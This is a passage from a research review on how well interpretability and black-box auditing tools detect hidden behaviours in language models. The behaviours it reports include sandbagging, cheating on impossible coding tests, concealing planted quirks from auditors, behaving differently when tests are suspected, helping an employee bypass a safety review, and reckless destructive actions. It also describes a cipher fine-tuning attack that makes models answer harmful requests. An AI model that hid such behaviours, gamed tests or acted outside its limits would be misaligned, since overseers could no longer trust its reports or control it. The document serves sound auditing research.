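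Nobody used SAEs during the game. Afterwards, the researchers applied an SAE trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, which the red team had made from that model. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But on the same tasks, the original Llama's most active feature was labelled as explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything. An auditor could have mistaken that for sandbagging too. Even knowing the answers, the researchers disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped.

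Training was the most effective approach. Fine-tuning a sandbagger on one correct answer from a task restored its full performance on that task. The blue team caught Cedar this way in phase two but ran out of time to try the method on Oak's security puzzles. In a later test, it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. But training on a single example also raised harmless Baobab's score on science questions by ten points. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because using it on a model that wasn't sandbagging does no harm.

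The results come from one blue team and ten models across a trial game and the final one, so they can't establish how often any tool works. But they are evidence against the idea that white-box tools fail first when a problem is well hidden. The black-box methods failed on Cedar, while the probe pointed in the right direction. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes white-box methods as "significantly more promising" than black-box ones, though fragile and easily confused.

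### The same behaviours, better concealed

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison because it contains the same hidden behaviours in models that differ in how strongly they resist confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

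Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 fictional documents about an AI model called PRISM-4 and its behaviour, and were then given a system prompt that identified them as PRISM-4. At this stage, many of the models would admit to the behaviour. Transcript-trained models confessed in response to about 9% of prompts, and document-trained models to about 51%.

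The next step was to train the models not to confess. An automated interrogator extracted confessions from a language model playing the part of a model with a planted behaviour, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the admissions. The weaker training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger training also penalised the original confessions, and the models confessed even less often. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one and two strengths of training against confession, there are 56 models.

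The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

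Five of the tools were white-box:

- an SAE, which listed the most active features on 50 general questions meant to draw out hidden behaviours
- the logit lens, applied to the same questions
- an activation oracle, asked about the activations on those questions
- honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations as it responds
- prefill steering, which adds a direction associated with answers that begin with a confession

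The table gives the agent's average success rate with these tools.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Conversation only | With a white-box tool | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% | 46.9% | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | Weaker | 33.5% | 34.4% | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | – | – | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | Stronger | – | – | −3.8 |

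*AuditBench* doesn't label the two percentages for transcript-trained models with weaker training. The order above assumes the tool's result comes first, as it usually does in the paper. The difference is under a percentage point either way.

White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit and were a hindrance with those trained harder to hide their behaviour. This is close to what we would expect if tools fail where they are needed. Models in the last row are less likely than those in the first to reveal their behaviour when questioned, so an overseer depends more on other tools. They aren't more harmful, because the behaviours are the same in every row. Whether four averages are enough to establish a trend is a separate, statistical question.

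Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded in 22.3% of runs with honesty steering, compared with 35.5% using conversation alone. The published averages imply that the other four white-box tools added about 11 points on document-trained models with weaker training, but made little difference across the remaining three kinds of model, adding between zero and one point on average.

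The stronger training made little difference to how often the agent succeeded through ordinary conversation. Its overall success rate of 35.5% without extra tools implies a rate of about 34% on models with the stronger training and 37% on the others. The agent mostly caught models by seeing them misbehave, and the training taught them not to admit the behaviour, but didn't teach them to stop it. Flattery, for example, is visible in nearly every answer a flattering model gives. The stronger training reduced the benefit of the white-box tools much more.

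The figures come from a corrected version of the experiment. Some of the data for the stronger training had accidentally taught models to write the user's next message after finishing their own. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and ran the experiments again.

### Black-box tools on the same models

The most successful tools were black-box ones in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for the agent, ran them on the model under test and returned all the results. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with a tool that had the tested model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, 53.2% with one that had it write the user's message instead of the assistant's, and 51.6% with one that supplied the opening words of its answer.

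Most of that advantage disappeared on transcript-trained models with the stronger training. On these models, none of the 12 extra tools, black-box or white-box, improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine made the agent less successful. The decline on the hardest models therefore affects black-box tools as well as interpretability tools.

On document-trained models, however, stronger training did affect white-box tools in particular. Their uplift fell from 6.7 points to −3.5, while the agent's success rate with text continuation fell only from 86.6% to 82.6%. Text continuation had an unusual advantage here because these models had learned their behaviour by predicting documents about it, and could produce something similar when prompted to continue a document. A flaw that the training data didn't describe wouldn't leave such an obvious trace.

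AuditBench and the Institute's game thus give opposite rankings of black-box and white-box tools. This may be partly because the models were hiding different things. Most AuditBench behaviours occur in conversation, so the right prompt can elicit them. A sandbagging model fails on purpose, and if it does so convincingly, it looks like a model that lacks the ability. The tools also differed, as AuditBench's agent didn't have a deception probe, which was the Institute's most useful white-box tool.

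Sheshadri and colleagues say that the tools' effectiveness depends heavily on how the model was trained, but they don't explain why training a model not to confess would make its activations less informative. Some of the tools may have been detecting confessions that the model was close to making. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from questions designed to draw out the behaviour, and prefill steering pushes the model towards confessing. If training removed the tendency to confess, it could also have removed some of what these tools were detecting.

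Results from a natural-language autoencoder provide some weak evidence that interpretability tools help less when a model has been trained to keep a secret. An online post, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, applied one to the AuditBench models and to versions with no training against confession. A language model given a selection of the autoencoder's descriptions of activations identified about 40% of the behaviours in models without this training, 31% after the weaker kind and none after the stronger kind. A more lenient score, for whether the descriptions contained strong evidence of the behaviour, fell by 54% under the stronger training, from 0.177 to 0.082. The post calls the lenient score robust despite this drop, and it used only five runs per model. Still, the method's performance fell most under the stronger training, which is also where white-box tools did worst in AuditBench.

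The training in AuditBench targeted only the models' answers, and the Institute's rules kept its red team from training against white-box detectors. Neither experiment therefore tested models trained against a particular explanation method or probe. Such training can make the tool's results misleading, as Heo, Joo and Moon found for explanation methods in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) and later researchers found for probes.

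### When investigators don't use the evidence

An ideal investigator would ignore a useless tool, so access to one couldn't make its results worse. The negative uplifts in AuditBench therefore reflect the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but the agent using it still fails to find the behaviour.

In one example, the SAE worked as intended. The model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. When the agent investigated the document-trained version with weaker training against confession, it identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active features included some about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which gave the agent a reason to ask about AI policy. The model's answers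 then revealed the bias.

As in OpenAI's persona study, the SAE revealed the problem even though it came from the original Llama, not the altered model. The agent didn't have to trust the feature labels, since it could check its suspicion by asking questions. It found this behaviour even more often with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with either prepared text continuation or prepared opening words.

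In another case, the agent got quite a good clue but didn't use it. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but it never tried an impossible problem, so it never saw the cheating. Somebody who already knew about the behaviour would immediately have seen why the feature mattered, but the agent had to work out the behaviour from the feature.

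Sometimes the agent barely used a tool. In two thirds of runs with the basic version of the text-continuation tool, which let it ask for continuations one at a time, it never asked for any. It succeeded only about 15% of the time with this version on the document-trained behaviours that the prepared version reliably revealed. Both versions exploit the same weakness in the model, so the difference comes from how much work the agent had to do for itself.

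Tools could also distract the agent. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent put its effort into investigating them. Petri, a black-box automated auditor, also distracted the agent by supplying summaries of conversations it had already held with the model. After reading these, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which it almost never considered otherwise. With the summaries, the agent found some behaviours more often but missed others that it usually caught.

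The Institute's blue team had a similar problem, although its members were people with weeks of working time between them. Their probe gave good evidence about Cedar, but they set it aside because they couldn't tell it from the false alarms. Better tools alone might not have been enough in either experiment. An investigator also needs a way to know when a tool is working on the model at hand, as the blue team did when it rejected Oak's probe.

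This makes it harder to say how much less reliable the tools themselves became on secretive models, since a faint signal may be as accurate as a strong one but easier to overlook. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents might recover some of the lost benefit, though they can't recover information that the tool never provided.

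### Training models to report their own behaviour

The model under test could also do the interpreting. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed an adapter that makes an altered model describe what its training taught it. An auditor needs access to the model's weights to attach the adapter but doesn't have to read any activations.

To train it, the researchers started with an original model M, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies to have different known behaviours. One copy adds mistakes when a user asks it to correct spelling, and another plays down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, A, to work on all of them. If Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behaviour, x is a question about the model's habits and y is a correct description of the behaviour, training minimises

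−log p(y | x), computed by the model M + Δᵢ + A,

averaged over the copies and questions. Only A changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to produce a different description for each copy, it can't succeed by memorising one answer. It has to make use of whatever Δᵢ changed in the model. A second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time on 50 of the 56 models, although none of the models used to train the adapter had learned to resist confessing as the AuditBench models had. The adapter's lead over black-box tools may be smaller than these figures suggest, since the corrected AuditBench results put text continuation at 58.0%, but its lead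 over the earlier white-box tools was much larger.

The adapter also helped on models from both of the 2025 games. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, which had learned 52 habits that exploit biases in a reward model. Over 100 questions, the replica's answers revealed 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without. They never revealed the objective that connected the habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model, so an auditor would still have had to work that out.

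A version of the adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers for the Institute's two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. The claims didn't match what Cedar and Oak did, and a single claim would be weak evidence of sandbagging. Only the higher rate was evidence, so an auditor would need suitable models for comparison.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested an attack that is hard for a developer to find by reading the training data. A malicious customer fine-tunes a model on encrypted text until it answers harmful requests written in the same cipher but still refuses those in plain text. The researchers built nine such models with different ciphers. They asked each one a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, and a language model condensed the answers into five guesses. At least one guess was correct in 57.8%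 of attempts, and the method worked at least once on seven of the nine models. The answers described the models' compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the ciphers.

Larger models with an adapter reported their behaviour more accurately. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours of the kinds seen in training rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Accuracy without an adapter stayed below 10% at every size. Even very small adapters worked to some extent, which suggests that the models already contained the information and needed only a small change to report it. Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors showed a similar trend. The evidence for the adapter covers only behaviours like those it has learned to report.

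The main weakness is that a model with none of the behaviours used in the adapter's training still tends to report having some of them, especially when researchers attach the adapter to the original, unaltered model. Every copy used to train the adapter had something to report, so the adapter got little training in reporting nothing.

The method is also less sensitive to behaviours that were already in the original model. The researchers tested this with two AuditBench models that never admitted their behaviours under direct questioning, using each as the original model for training a new adapter. With the adapter attached, the models described their hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours had been added after the adapter's training. The method is therefore better suited to checking what a customer or a later round of training has done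 to a model than to checking the model the developer started with.

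## Do results on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours nobody planted?

The introspection adapter was most sensitive to behaviours that researchers had just added by fine-tuning. Most other successes in auditing games also involve such behaviours, which a model usually learns from thousands of conversations or documents about one subject. A flaw that arose on its own would come from much broader training, and nobody would have written examples of it. If narrow training leaves a distinctive pattern in the activations, the tools may have been detecting that pattern, and they could do much worse on flaws without it. Anthropic left a similar question open about its sleeper-agent probe.

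### The trace that narrow training leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this mark by running fine-tuned models and their originals on ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They took 10,000 samples, recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens, and calculated for each position

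δ = average of (h from the fine-tuned model − h from the original).

Averaging cancels out changes that depend on the particular text. Suppose the differences on three texts are (2.1, 0.6), (1.9, −0.5) and (2.0, −0.1). Their average is (2, 0). The changes in the second entry cancel, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever the text.

δ was often large enough to interpret, whereas it would have been close to zero if fine-tuning had affected the model only in relevant situations. The researchers interpreted it in two ways. A technique called Patchscope inserts δ at the end of a prompt that repeats each of several words, so that the model tends to continue with whatever word δ most resembles. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answers unrelated requests. One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.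 For this model, Patchscope produced "cat" and "kitty". When the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original. Some of the models had learned false facts, some had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and some had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the general subject of the training, and higher grades required details.

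| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Models graded 2 or more | Models graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscope and steering results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Patchscope and steering results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because an agent could earn a 2 by saying that a model had learned about baking cakes, without identifying any of the false claims it had learned. Still, the advantage over conversation is very large, and the agent achieved most of it without seeing any relevant input. This is unusual, since most of the tools discussed so far work poorly on a backdoor when its trigger is absent.

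The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cake-related text at every token, and there are no other documents in training on which this would make its predictions worse. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model and replaced only the part of each activation that lay along δ with the original model's. For example, if δ points along the first entry, a fine-tuned activation of (5, 4) and an original activation of (3, 1) give (3, 4). This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse at it, but replacing the activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect.

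Mixing unrelated text into the training data should therefore remove the trace, because a constant bias towards cakes makes the model worse at predicting that text. Even one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But in one small Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less for the agent to find.

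The trace seems to be specific to narrow training. Training a model to chat changes it in many ways, but Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of that training with the same method. When they compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, the agent still identified the narrow subject about as well, even though the difference now included the effects of chat training. *Diff Mining*, which compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens rather than their activations, also finds a trace of the fine-tuning on unrelated text.

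### One quirk taught in seven ways

These results suggest that planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find, but they don't separate the effect of how a model learned a behaviour from the effect of how strongly it shows it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks. Some learned eight false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and some mentioned submarines in any discussion of the military.

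The researchers trained each quirk into models using seven methods. In six, they further trained a finished model on example conversations, on documents that worked the quirk in, or on pairs of answers from which it learned to prefer one. They used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident. The researchers repeated the stage of training in which OLMo 2, the main model in the study, learned from preferred and rejected answers, but changed part of the data to favour the quirk. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers have published all of its training data.

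The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the speed of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On new prompts about the relevant subject, nearly all the models showed the quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the version that had it blended into its normal training. On other prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. The researchers checked that a language model reading ordinary responses could rarely guess the quirk, and left out a group of models with a quirk about submarines that failed this check.

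Finally, they used distillation, training another 96 models (the students) to imitate responses written by a model that already had the quirk (the teacher). Every student had a different architecture from its teacher, because a model can pick up a closely related model's traits even from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

The researchers tested how readable the quirks were by giving an activation oracle the activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that didn't know the quirk then tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. The table shows its success rate for the better of two layers.

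| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, blended into the normal preference stage | 10.8% |
| Imitating another trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Comparable models showed the quirk to users about equally often, but the oracle's success varied severalfold depending on how each model had learned it. With steering, too, the blended models were usually the hardest or second hardest to read. The logit lens was less consistent and did relatively well on the blended version of the Italian food quirk. SAEs gave so little valid signal on any of the models that the researchers left them out of the main results.

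Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant a quirk often has an unnatural style, which affects the model beyond the quirk itself. A student is trained only on the teacher's responses, in which the quirk appears among ordinary writing. This would also explain why retraining the submarine models on newly generated data left the quirk as strong as before but generally harder to read. Reordering the training data made little difference, but they tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read with the tools anyway.

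Diluting the training data with unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to read. In eight comparisons between OLMo models trained with and without this dilution, the oracle did substantially worse on the diluted model in two, substantially better in two, and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues found a large and consistent drop with much less dilution. The results may differ partly because Minder and colleagues kept the amount of false-fact data fixed, so dilution could weaken the behaviour as well as its trace, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong. The two studies also used different tools for much of their testing.

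The models in the newer study have only about a billion parameters, while those in AuditBench have 70 billion. Lie detectors and introspection adapters both worked better on larger models, so the low success rates may not apply to frontier models. Even the blended quirks came from deliberately edited data and were introduced in a single late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks acquired earlier to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this.

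If flaws that arise on their own resemble the blended quirks, success rates from auditing games overstate how well the tools would detect them. That would mostly be a problem with the benchmarks, but it also bears on the need for inspection, because missing an unknown flaw in a deployed model might cause harm, while missing a planted flaw in a test model does not. But all three quirks were harmless, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a dangerous natural flaw would be harder to detect than a trivial one.

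### What makes a test model realistic?

The obvious response is to build better model organisms, but researchers disagree about how. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, including student models with preference-trained teachers, and always reporting how often the behaviour appears.

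Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, advise against routinely mixing chat data into the training. They argue that a good model organism should differ from the original model only in the planted behaviour, keeping the same knowledge, conversation and reasoning style. To test different training methods, they gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data made the models' reasoning style less like the original's in all six comparisons. With one source of chat data, for example, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% in the original. Training on preferences generally did less damage than training on example answers.

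They also recommend moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

Setting q = 0.8 keeps 80% of the change fine-tuning made to each weight, so a weight that had risen from 1.0 to 1.5 becomes 1.4. In one model with an age bias, the bias was as common at q = 0.8 as after full fine-tuning, and it fell below the required rate only at q = 0.6 or less. Meanwhile, the model recovered much of the medical accuracy it had lost.

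These biased models also show that narrow training doesn't always leave an obvious trace. Patchscope found almost nothing related to the biases in the average activation difference, even in models trained without any chat data. This may be because the training data also included similar questions about patients outside the targeted group, and the model had to answer those as usual. A constant shift towards the bias would have made those answers worse.

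Wang, Bau and Wallace then examined 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had made. The logit lens worked better on the more realistic models, which had kept more of the original's general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). In one pair, both models gave the false cake facts 71% of the time, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens showed words related to the quirk more often in the undamaged model.

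So narrow training can make a planted behaviour too easy to find, by leaving a trace that gives it away, or too hard, by damaging the model in ways that obscure it. The correlations don't prove that damage was the cause, and they were not consistent across behaviours. Among the medical models, those with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias revealed less about it if they had kept more of their conversational ability. Nobody yet knows how much to adjust a success rate on model organisms to predict performance on natural flaws.

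### Explaining behaviour that arose on its own

Tools can instead be tested on behaviours that nobody planted, but then nobody knows the right answer in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) address this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by experimenting on the prompt. Their system, CHIVE, collects responses to real users' requests and looks for odd behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt to see which changes make the behaviour more or less common.

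For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B often misread a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplied a random fraction by the first input, rounded down and added the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

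CHIVE turns each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It labels the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming the inputs lowered the rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit is labelled true. False claims are often plausible because they come from ideas the agent thought worth testing.

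Because of the gap between 15 and 50 points, chance decides few of the labels. If a behaviour occurs half the time, a rate measured on 30 responses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13. An edit with no real effect would therefore very rarely change the measured rate by 50 points. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once, and results that another agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about the smaller Qwen3-8B, about half of them true.

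They then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the labels. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions for either model. On Gemma, across different numbers of consultations and amounts of output, the tools changed the AUROC by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

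Poor use of the tools could explain such a result, as it could in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues tried predictors from OpenAI and Google, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had another Claude model spend a night improving the prompts and settings, but the tools still didn't help. The predictor did use them, and they sometimes led it to the right answer, for example by showing that a model had memorised something. About as often, they misled it or left out information it needed.

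The tools' output suggests why. It almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. In the code example, a list of active concepts might well include function inputs, maximum values and random numbers. Anyone reading the conversation can see that it is about those things, but the predictor needs to know which of them led to the mistake.

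Planted behaviours are easier to investigate because the concept that reveals them is often out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can check which concepts are active just before it replies and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this is the main reason the same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. In the natural cases they studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stood out.

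How much this result matters for auditing depends on how similar auditing is to predicting the effect of an edit. Such predictions have no practical value themselves, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability is most useful when no edit would settle the question, such as when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. In that case, the activations may show the cause even if the conversation doesn't, so reading them could help more than it did here. Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a stand-in for such cases and consider the failure a bad sign, but it is indirect evidence.

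The test also allowed tools to read activations but not to change them. This rule was reasonable, because steering a model and observing the effect would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. But it excluded the kind of method that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody knows how well even a perfect reader of activations would have done, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

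Karvonen and colleagues also didn't select behaviours for harm. One model helped an employee get round a safety review because a line in its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold", but another plotted a sine wave instead of the user's data. They investigated only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, which excludes the rare failures that worry overseers most. The result therefore suggests that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but we can't tell from it whether the tools do worse on dangerous natural behaviours than on harmless ones.

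Training a model to explain itself has a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But when the researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models seem to have learned general facts about the behaviour that any observer could learn, rather than consulted their own internals. These results are less encouraging than those from introspection adapters on planted behaviours.

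### What developers have found in frontier models

The best evidence on the other side comes from system cards, which are developers' own reports on new models. The 2025 experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 concerned a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted, in a model about to be released. Anthropic has continued this work. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, suppressing that awareness, and looking for unspoken awareness of a grader during training.

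*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that card, reports that white-box analysis found unverbalised awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. It also gives results for individual model turns.

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
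| In both | 0.3% |

Clear signs of awareness appeared in 7.6% of turns, and in about six out of seven of those turns, they appeared only in the activations. If the activation readings are right, someone monitoring only the model's text would have missed the awareness in most of those turns.

*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same unofficial summary, says that part of this work used an SAE that Anthropic trained on a copy of the model saved during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. This avoids relying on an SAE made for a much earlier model. It included features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Another page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and checked features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of tests. Anthropic was therefore looking for unplanted problems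 during training.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that the actions were transgressive. This was hard to learn from behaviour alone, and it matters because a model that knows it is breaking a rule needs a different fix from one that has misunderstood the rule. But the reckless actions were visible in ordinary tests, so the analyses helped explain the problem but did not discover it.

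The most recent figures come from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model had made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because the earlier measure covered only whether the model considered that it might be in a test.

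The criticism is that Anthropic says little about how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. If a model behaves better than usual when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. The audit is still a fair guide if the model merely mentions the suspicion and carries on. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the tests, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, would help to show which is happening.

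The CHIVE results are another reason for caution about the 43%. In that study, the tools usually detected the relevant concepts but did not help identify which one had caused a behaviour. The new score requires that kind of link between an internal state and a choice. Anthropic's investigator may be better at finding such links, but the activations alone may not be enough to establish them. Evidence that a model represents the idea of a test is probably more reliable than evidence that the idea changed its decision.

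Awareness of tests is also a favourable case for white-box tools, because auditors already suspected it and knew what to look for, and because it comes up often in both audits and ordinary text. A rare trigger for a behaviour nobody had imagined would have none of these advantages.

Some other discoveries of behaviours nobody planted seem less dependent on knowing what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural-language autoencoder to investigate a model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool pointed to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In another case, a model ignored a wrong result from a calculator and reported the right answer, which it had already worked out while reading the question.

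Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was needed to come up with these explanations. They described four such behaviours to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked each for its five best guesses. For every behaviour, the correct explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. The tool could still be used to decide between plausible explanations, but it failed to help with that in their own test. It could still be useful for drawing attention to a behaviour that nobody had noticed, since a model can't guess the cause of a behaviour that hasn't been described to it.

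System cards also can't report what the tools missed. If a probe or feature failed to respond to half of a model's suspicions about being tested, the published rate would be too low, and it would look reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

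## How could the relation between reliability and need be measured?

None of the experiments described so far measured need. Researchers compared trained networks with random ones, familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, and open models with secretive ones. In each comparison, the harder case was at best a proxy for the more dangerous one. A direct test has to estimate both how reliable a tool is on each model and how much harm its failure there would cause.

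### A formula for the gap

Let r be the chance that a tool catches the problem in a particular model, and let n be the need, the harm that would follow if it missed. The ordinary average, E[r], counts every model equally. Need-weighted reliability counts each model in proportion to the harm at stake:

R = E[nr] / E[n].

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so Cov(n, r) = E[nr] − E[n]E[r]. Dividing by E[n] gives

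R − E[r] = Cov(n, r) / E[n].

The left side is need-weighted reliability minus average reliability. Since average need is positive, this difference has the same sign as the covariance. The claim that tools fail where people need them means that the difference is negative.

Suppose there are 990 ordinary models with reliability r = 0.95 and need n = 1, and 10 dangerous ones with r = 0.5 and n = 100. Average reliability is (990 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5) / 1,000, or 0.946. Need-weighted reliability is (990 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.5) / (990 + 1,000), or 0.724, so the gap is about −0.22. The tool misses about 5% of the problems, which account for about 28% of the potential harm.

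The correlation coefficient would be a poor substitute for the gap. In this example it is −1, because there are only two kinds of model. It would still be −1 if the tool caught 94% of the dangerous problems, even though the gap would shrink to −0.005.

The size of the gap also depends on the scale for need, which is largely a matter of judgement:

| Need of each dangerous model | Average reliability | Need-weighted reliability | Gap, in percentage points |
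|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.6% | 90.9% | −3.7 |
| 100 | 94.6% | 72.4% | −22.2 |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 54.1% | −40.5 |

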